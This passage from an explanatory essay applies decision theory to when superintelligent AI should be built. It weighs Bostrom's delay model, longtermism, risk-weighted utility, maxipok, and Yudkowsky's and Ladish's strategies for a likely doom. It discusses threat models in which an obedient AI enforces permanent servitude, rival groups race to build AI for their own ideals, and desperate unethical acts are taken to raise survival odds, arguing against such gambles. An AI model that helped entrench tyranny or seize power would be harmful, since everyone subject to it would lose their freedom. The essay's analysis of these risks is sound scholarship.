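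A ceiling on the value of a long life would change the answer far more. Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that a person gains little by living much beyond seventy. He rejects it, partly because old age today usually comes with illness and loneliness, which he expects superintelligence to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value being alive, but not of how much anyone would value life after 800 years.

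One simplification makes Bostrom's model favour shorter delays. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because that constant rate gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today are some decades from death, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a best delay of about 11 years in the third row of the table, instead of 8 months. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate among these people would rise as they aged, but the best delay is probably still years rather than months.

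### What readers objected to

Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, where many readers disliked it. Several complaints were about the people the model leaves out. Parents want their children to have good lives, and many people want humanity to continue after them. One reader said the surgery comparison ignored the patient's own wishes. Another pointed out that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to stake everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity might then have died out long ago.

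Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the interests of existing people as the whole of ethics, but thought it worth working out what they imply. One reader defended him by arguing that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, since they have fewer children than ever and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. In one survey, participants asked directly about human extinction did not rate it as uniquely bad. This suggests that people care more about those already alive, but it is far from showing that they would trade humanity's whole future for longer lives.

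Another objection goes back to the zero level. Bostrom's model has three outcomes: ordinary life, a very long life, and death. A reader suggested a fourth, in which powerful people use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone objected that masters would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better. The reply was that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake. Medical technology that could keep people alive for 1,400 years would make such a future worse. If a year of servitude is as bad as a year of ordinary life is good, a 3% chance of 1,400 such years lowers expected utility by the equivalent of 42 ordinary years, more than the 40 that people would have had without AI.

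Readers also complained that the choice was too narrow, because ordinary medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, and people could have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer. He had modelled a sharp fall in the death rate before launch but had not estimated how likely it was.

The paper does not recommend any policy, and it lists ways that a badly run pause could backfire, including enforcement that makes the world more totalitarian. One reader predicted that people would quote it as a case for speed anyway. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, introduced it with the line "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Haggstrom, who at 58 could not expect to live through a delay of centuries, also read it as an argument for acceleration in *Full speed ahead*, and called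 that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

The answer changes for someone who counts future people as much as present ones. If humanity could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose about one hundred-millionth of that future, while extinction would lose nearly all of it. Waiting ten years would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by even 0.000001 percentage points, as long as the wait itself was safe. Bostrom likewise argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right if they reduced the risk to humanity.

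Waiting is never completely safe, since a war or an engineered disease could end humanity first. Take the third row of the table again, with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, and suppose these other dangers carry a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. To give humanity the best chance of surviving, developers should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. For the people now alive, Bostrom's formula gave a wait of 8 months, when the risk would be nearly 19%.

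Binder (2021) studies this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk than that. Binder therefore worries that spreading safety techniques won't always make humanity safer, because selfish developers may respond to a safer AI by launching it sooner.

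Most people probably fall between caring only about those now alive and counting every possible descendant equally. One of Bostrom's readers modelled this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the same row of the table, this modest concern for the future lengthens the delay from 8 months to about 11 years and cuts the risk at launch from nearly 19% to about 6%.

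### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

In the models so far, risk aversion comes from the utility function, because extra money or extra years do less and less good. Some philosophers think people may also be cautious about utility itself. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She is certain to see 49 at one nature reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. Maximising expected utility means taking the gamble, which averages 50, but choosing the certain 49 seems perfectly sensible.

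The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this, called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome, which a person is sure to do at least as well as, and then adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the chance of getting it. With two outcomes, the value of an option is

worst + R(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the probability of the best outcome. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², an even chance of something better counts as only a quarter, so Sheila's gamble is worth 25 and she takes the certain 49. With more than two outcomes, each step up from one outcome to the next gets the weight R of the chance of doing at least that well. The theory gives up the independence axiom, so it is a real departure from expected utility and not just another choice of utility function.

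With R(p) = p², the strategies in the running example have these values:

Careful: −10 + 0.02² × 110 = −9.96

Fast: −100 + 0.2² × 200 = −92

Each strategy's value is now close to that of its worst outcome, and the careful strategy leads by 82 points instead of 52.2. A risk-seeking person would use a function that raises small probabilities. She could then prefer the fast strategy without ignoring any outcome, but she would have to be extremely risk-seeking. If R is a power of p, she would have to treat the 20% chance of success as about 63%. Unlike a follower of Goetz's rule, she would still reject the fast strategy if its failures became bad enough.

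The same weighting lowers the acceptable risk in the earlier models, because it puts extra weight on the worst outcome, which in both models is extinction. With p², the acceptable risk for Jones's singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.6% when γ is 2. Bostrom's falls from 97% to 83% if the two life expectancies are treated as certain.

### When risk aversion favours extinction

If some futures are worse than extinction, that weight goes to them instead. Pettigrew uses this to challenge longtermism, the view that ensuring a long, good future for humanity is among the most urgent priorities. Longtermists usually rely on expected utility, and Pettigrew asks what follows if they are risk-averse.

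He imagines four futures and measures each in years of extremely happy human life, with non-existence at zero.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely, or to an imaginary one that works for a peaceful end to humanity and makes extinction slightly more likely. Either gift changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. By expected utility, preventing extinction is much better because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. The first gift adds the equivalent of about a billion very happy years.

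Now let R(p) = p^1.5, which is only moderate risk aversion. In Sheila's position, someone with this function would take 36 species for certain over an even chance of 100 or none. The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is its probability raised to the power of 1.5, or about one in 32 million. The miserable future is the worst, and its weight rises to about one in 7 million. The miserable future therefore gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. With these weights, humanity's future is worth less than zero, and the donor should give to the charity that hastens humanity's end.

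Pettigrew does not recommend doing so. He expects many readers to take the result as a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong, and says he doesn't know which conclusion to draw.

This comparison assumes that the best future is only as good as the worst is bad. That can be questioned, because a flourishing civilisation would also produce art, science and friendship, which may be valuable beyond the pleasure they give. If they make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, preventing extinction is again the better choice. But for someone slightly more risk-averse, with a power of 1.6, even 8 times as good is not enough.

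Pettigrew finds that changing the probability of extinction doesn't affect his result, but changing the probability of misery can reverse it. If the miserable future had a one in 100 million chance, its weight would be about one in 67 million, less than half that of the happy future, and the donor should go back to preventing extinction. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, so the argument doesn't support confident advice.

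Donors can also try to improve the future instead of only changing how likely it is to exist. Pettigrew allows both charities to spend some of their money this way. With a power of 1.5, the charity that prevents extinction soon becomes the better choice, but with a power of 2 it remains worse even after large improvements. Someone who fears a miserable future has good reason to work directly on making it less likely, which doesn't require giving up the chance of a happy one.

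A further objection is that one person's dislike of risk shouldn't decide the fate of everyone else. Pettigrew replies with an example in which the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where a fall would badly injure them all. Five would want to go on and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a person who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He doesn't give the most cautious a veto, since governments may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people find the danger unacceptable. Applied to AI, this means that a bold developer shouldn't rely on their own attitude to risk when the decision also puts everyone else at risk.

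But risk aversion doesn't always favour delay. Suppose a careful strategy has a 60% chance of +100 and a 40% chance of a lasting tyranny worth −20, while a fast one has an even chance of +100 or extinction, worth 0. Expected utility favours the careful strategy by 52 to 50. With R(p) = p², the careful strategy is worth −20 + 0.36 × 120 = 23.2 and the fast one 25, so someone this risk-averse should choose the fast one. Goetz feared this kind of tyranny, yet his own rule ignores its negative value and favours the careful strategy by 60 to 50. Maximin ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It favours the fast strategy here, but the careful one in the running example.

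## If failure is almost certain, should one count only the ways to succeed?

When all successes are equally good, total positive utility is proportional to the chance of success, so someone following Goetz's rule picks the strategy most likely to succeed. In the running example, she compares a 20% chance of success with a 2% chance and doesn't need to know anything about the failures.

People who expect AI to end badly can come to think this way without having heard of Goetz. If nearly every path leads to disaster, it seems natural to stop comparing disasters and work on whatever could still turn out well.

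### Maxipok

In the early 2000s Bostrom proposed a rule of the same form, which he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an OK outcome. An OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people trying to do good on a large scale, not as a complete theory of choice.

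Maxipok defines success more strictly than Goetz's rule does. Suppose humanity settles permanently into a pleasant but stagnant society worth +5, when it could have built one worth +100. Goetz's rule counts the +5, but maxipok classes this future as a failure, along with extinction.

Bostrom and Goetz reached opposite conclusions because they assumed different facts. Bostrom used maxipok to argue for caution, since even a very long delay can be right if it makes humanity safer. This assumes that people can wait and can use the time to make AI safer. Goetz assumed that waiting almost surely leads to tyranny. If caution has a 2% chance of success and haste has a 20% chance of the same success, maxipok recommends haste, as Goetz's rule does. If caution's chance is 60% instead, both rules recommend caution.

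Bostrom also had a reason for ignoring the differences between failures. If a good future could contain trillions of happy lives, its value may be so large that these differences hardly matter. In the running example, expected utility favours the careful strategy when success is worth 100 but the fast one when success is worth more than 390, even with every failure fully counted. Above 390, maxipok is a shortcut to the same answer. The shortcut fails if a disaster can be as vast as a success, as a permanent tyranny over trillions of people would be.

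Recent critics of maxipok argue that successful futures may differ greatly in value. The rule works best if futures fall into two groups, one nearly worthless and the other nearly ideal. In *Why I do not have bimodal prediction on future value*, Lovre rejects a common forecast of this kind, in which everyone dies if the first very powerful AI is unsafe and something like utopia follows if it is safe. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* argues that even a world most people would call a utopia could miss most of the value it might have had. One possible reason is that a future's value is the product of several factors. If there were ten factors and humanity achieved 80% of what was possible on each, it would get only about 11% of the possible value.

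Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and its future if it survives would have 10% of the best possible value. One project would raise the chance of survival to 82%. Another would leave it at 80% but raise the value of that future to 15%. The first adds 0.2% of the best possible value in expectation and the second adds 4%, twenty times as much. If any surviving future counts as OK, maxipok recommends the first project and gives the second no credit. Bostrom could reply that a future with 10% of the possible value is itself an existential catastrophe, but then the second project's credit depends on where he draws the line. With the line at 12%, the project would turn every surviving future into a success, but with the line at 20% it would still get no credit. Goetz's rule handles this example better because it counts how good each success is.

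### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish takes most of the post seriously despite its April Fools' Day date, and reports having heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was so low that people would struggle to stay motivated. Even doubling it, he wrote, would take it "from 0% to 0%", meaning from one very small number to another. He suggested they aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by the log-odds of survival.

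The odds of survival are p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of surviving. Their base-2 logarithm is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Odds after one more bit | New chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

By this measure, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% achieves as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Ten bits would raise it from 0.1% to just over 50%, so enough small contributions could save everyone, though Yudkowsky told his readers not to get their hopes up. *MIRI’s death with dignity but in 80 seconds* describes this as a change of goal, from human survival to "my actions increase the log-odds that humanity survives this century". A person can make progress towards the new goal even if survival remains out of reach.

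Maximising expected log-odds literally leads to strange decisions. Suppose a free experiment would reveal whether humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%, and the two are equally likely. Before the experiment, the chance is 0.55%. But the average of the two possible log-odds corresponds to a chance of only 0.32%, so someone maximising expected log-odds would refuse the experiment.

When a reader raised this problem, Yudkowsky replied that people should maximise the probability itself in the long run, and that log-odds are a short-term guide for someone who expects more opportunities later. He compared using log-odds this way to a gambler turning down a 51% chance of doubling all her money because it comes with a 49% chance of bankruptcy. The bet is slightly favourable on its own, but losing it would stop her from making better bets later.

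He also warned against using near-certain doom to excuse desperate or unethical acts. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be because something went unexpectedly well and people were in a position to take advantage of it. To do that, they would need accurate beliefs, resources and other people's trust, all of which a desperate act can destroy. One reader argued for breaking ethical rules if doing so raised the chance of survival by even one in 100,000. Someone answered that people judge such tiny gains badly, and often mistake a loss for a gain.

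For example, suppose an act appears to raise the chance of survival from 1% to 1.1%. In 70% of cases the people planning it are right, but in the other 30% it backfires and halves the chance to 0.5%. The average chance of survival is then 0.92%, less than the original 1%, so they shouldn't do it. Even a follower of Goetz's rule should accept this reasoning, because it concerns only the chance of success, not the harm the act does to its victims.

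### Playing to your outs

Ladish, who works on AI safety, agreed with Yudkowsky's aim but found the idea of dying with dignity depressing. Ladish preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a draw that could still win a game you are losing. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could save her and play so that she can win if she draws one, because trying to limit the damage usually just means losing more slowly.

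Suppose a card player has one draw left from a deck of 40 cards. If she attacks now, either of two cards will win her the game next turn. If she defends, she will certainly lose, but by less. Attacking gives her a 5% chance of winning, so she should attack, even though she will almost certainly lose.

She can ignore how badly she might lose, like the participants in the laboratory games with a minimum score. But if a player would lose only the game by defending and might also lose her house by attacking, she should consider that larger loss as well as her outs.

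Yudkowsky and Ladish differ much less than their slogans suggest. Ladish writes that "the strategy is identical" and only the mindset differs. Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity" suggests a patient who has accepted death, while Ladish's "playing to your outs" suggests someone alert and still trying to win. People may just need different kinds of encouragement. One LessWrong reader thought that aiming for dignity meant giving up, while another said the post had finally persuaded them to work on making AI safe.

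Ladish's phrase could still lead people to put too much effort into one scheme. Suppose a particular method has a 1% chance of being workable, and preparing for it would then give humanity a 50% chance of survival. That preparation adds half a percentage point to the overall chance of survival. General preparation might give humanity only a 5% chance of survival, but in a broader set of favourable situations that are 20% likely, so it adds a full point. Yudkowsky recommended preparing for surprises that nobody can yet name. AI researchers can't list their outs the way a card player can. Ladish answers that people without a real out should spend most of their time looking for one, which might mean searching for new safety methods, recruiting talented researchers or finding ways to gain time. This makes the two approaches similar again.

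### What if the pessimist is wrong?

A person who thinks failure is almost certain should ask how sure she is of that estimate. Suppose her best model gives the careful strategy a 2% chance of success and the fast strategy 20%. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that the model is wrong about the careful strategy, and that the strategy's chance of success is really 60%. The careful strategy's overall chance of success is then 0.65 × 2% + 0.35 × 60% = 22.3%. This is higher than the fast strategy's 20%, so she should choose the careful strategy.

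In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Speyer similarly distinguishes what a person's best model predicts from what she should believe overall, because there is so much that nobody understands. The title refers to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens enormous harm if you refuse. He is probably lying, but if the threatened harm is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth could make paying seem worthwhile. Speyer argues that if the odds of survival really were that tiny, an appeal to how wonderful it would be to survive would have the same flaw. Goetz's argument from a "greater-than-epsilon" chance of success is open to this objection if the chance is only slightly greater than epsilon.

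Uncertainty also changes what people should work on. Suppose there is a 90% chance that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is 50%. A project that adds one bit, doubling the odds of survival, raises that chance by about 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. Weighted by the probability of each case, the gains are 0.09 and 1.67 points, so about 95% of the benefit comes from the hopeful case. A person who wants to raise the chance of success should therefore plan mainly for the possibility that her pessimism is mistaken. But a desperate act would also do the most damage in the hopeful case, because it would risk a 50% chance of survival rather than a 0.1% chance.

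### Assumptions that multiply

Planning only for success can also lead people to assume one lucky break after another. If a plan needs five independent things to go right, and each has a 30% chance, the plan has about a 0.24% chance of working. Someone who takes each one for granted, because they think everyone is doomed otherwise, ends up preparing for a world that almost certainly won't occur. Yudkowsky thought such people had stopped living in reality and would miss whatever good luck actually came.

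Ladish replies that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to start work on one of them even if the others seem unlikely. This is different from relying on "comfortable improbabilities". If humanity can survive only if governments learn to check what AI developers are doing, then a researcher loses nothing by assuming that such checks are possible and trying to design them, because if they aren't possible, no other work would have saved anyone. But if humanity could also survive without such checks, she should consider the other ways to survive before choosing what to work on.

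Goetz's fast strategy also needs three things to go right: the maverick team must finish first, its machine must turn out to be safe, and the machine must be able to stop the malicious project. If each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the plan succeeds 12.5% of the time, which is still better than 2%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the figure that people should compare with the alternatives, but it doesn't refute the plan.

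### Chances that other people still have

An act can raise the chance of success today but lower it overall by ruining something others could have done later. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival. A team could take a desperate step with a 51% chance of doubling this to 2% and a 49% chance of reducing it to zero. The expected chance of survival would be 1.02%, so the step looks slightly worthwhile.

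Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone else will make a breakthrough next year, which would raise the chance of survival to 50% unless the team has already ruined it. Without the desperate step, the overall chance is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%. With it, the chance is 0.51 × (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%), or about 3.5%. Even a 0.1% chance of the breakthrough would make the step a mistake, because the step was barely favourable to begin with.

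The team could reply that nobody else has a real chance, so there is nothing to ruin. It would have to be very confident of that, and it may not know what others are working on. A more promising step would be harder to reject. If a step had an 80% chance of raising the probability of survival to 20%, the team should take it unless the breakthrough was at least 60% likely.

### Options that will probably fail

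None of these objections makes it irrational to choose something that will probably fail. In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. He would take the 1% chance, and gives three arguments for doing so.

He first breaks the long shot into a series of ordinary gambles. Suppose you would swap the certainty of saving some number of people for a coin toss that saves twice as many or none. If you start with one life and make that swap seven times, you have about a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people. If you would accept that, you should certainly accept a 1% chance of saving 1,000.

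Next, he imagines drawing one of 100 numbered balls, where ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. Bob, one of the 1,000, doesn't care whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, since you are equally likely to draw either. So you can move Bob to ball 2, Sally to ball 3 and so on, until each ball saves ten people. You are now certain to save ten, which is better than saving one.

Finally, he asks what the 1,000 people would want if they were all drowning. Each has a 0.1% chance of living if you save one of them at random and a 1% chance if you take the gamble, so they would all want you to gamble.

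Carlsmith says that these cases are simplified, and that practical hesitations may reflect something missing from the numbers. A reader made the same point about emergencies, where you can often see that you can save one person but can't be sure that the chance of saving 1,000 is really 1%. Carlsmith also notes that if outcomes can be good without limit, the coin-toss argument leads to fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of a good enough outcome beats any certain good.

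His arguments support taking long shots, but not ignoring what happens when they fail. In his example, failure means that nobody is saved. Suppose a failed attempt would also drown 20 people standing safely on the shore. On average, the gamble would still save ten people but would kill 19.8, making it much worse than saving one for certain. Goetz's rule would leave out those deaths if they made the outcome negative, and would still recommend the gamble. The argument from what everyone would want also counts against Goetz in the running example. If everyone shared equally in the outcomes and judged them by expected utility, they would all prefer the careful strategy's −7.8 to the fast strategy's −60.

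### The value of the best futures

A different argument for taking risks is that people worry too much about avoiding doom and too little about how good the future could be. Suppose a widely acceptable AI project has a 90% chance of a good future worth 1 and a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0. A small group could instead try to build an AI devoted to its own ideal, with a 1% chance of a future worth 1,000 and a 99% chance of extinction. The first project has an expected utility of 0.9 and the second 10. No outcome is negative, so Goetz's rule gives the same result as expected utility and favours the second project, while Maxipok favours the first.

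Some utilitarians think the real difference is far greater than a factor of 1,000. They estimate that a future that uses all the stars' energy to run happy digital minds could contain 10¹⁵ times as much happiness as one with ten billion happy people around each star. On those figures, even a very small chance of the digital future outweighs a near-certainty of the other.

Forethought makes a more moderate case for caring about the best futures. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving future would achieve 10% of the possible value, the expected loss from extinction is 20% × 10% = 2% of the best possible value. The expected loss from surviving but falling short is 80% × 90% = 72%, 36 times as much. But the comparison reverses if failure is almost certain. With a 5% chance of survival, the expected loss is 9.5% from extinction and 4.5% from falling short. The argument also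 doesn't support haste, because people may need a long time to work out what an excellent future would be.

People disagree deeply about that. To some, a universe converted into happy digital minds sounds like a nightmare, with no forests, friendships or real challenges. The factor of 10¹⁵ also depends on value continuing to rise in proportion to the number of happy minds. If there is a limit to how good a future can be, a merely good future may be close to that limit, and a 99% chance of extinction would be far too great a risk to take for the remaining improvement.

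Anyone with an ideal could also make this argument. A religious movement or a nationalist party could use it to justify gambling on a world under its own law. Each would be risking other people's lives, and all of them could end up worse off even by their own standards.

Suppose two groups can cooperate, with an 80% chance of reaching a decent future worth 10 to each, so each expects 8. If one breaks away to pursue its own ideal, it has a 20% chance of a future worth 100 to itself and 1 to the other, so it expects 20 and the other expects 0.2. If both break away, they race, and each has only a 5% chance of achieving its ideal, so each expects about 5. Each group does better by breaking away whatever the other does, but if both break away, they are worse off than if they had cooperated.

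They could try to agree on a compromise. Many people want a free and flourishing Earth for their families and communities. That would take a tiny share of the resources in space, so a group that wants as many happy minds as possible could leave them the Earth and still get most of what it wants. In the earlier example, suppose a compromise had a 60% chance of success and gave the group half the value of its ideal future, or 500. The compromise's expected utility would be 300, thirty times that of the group's own gamble.

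"Convergence and Compromise", an essay in Forethought's series, discusses this kind of trade. Trade is harder if several groups want all the resources in space, and it may be impossible if a group thinks its ideal is worthless unless everyone lives by it. Such a group would gain nothing from sharing, so others would have a strong reason to stop it from building the AI first.
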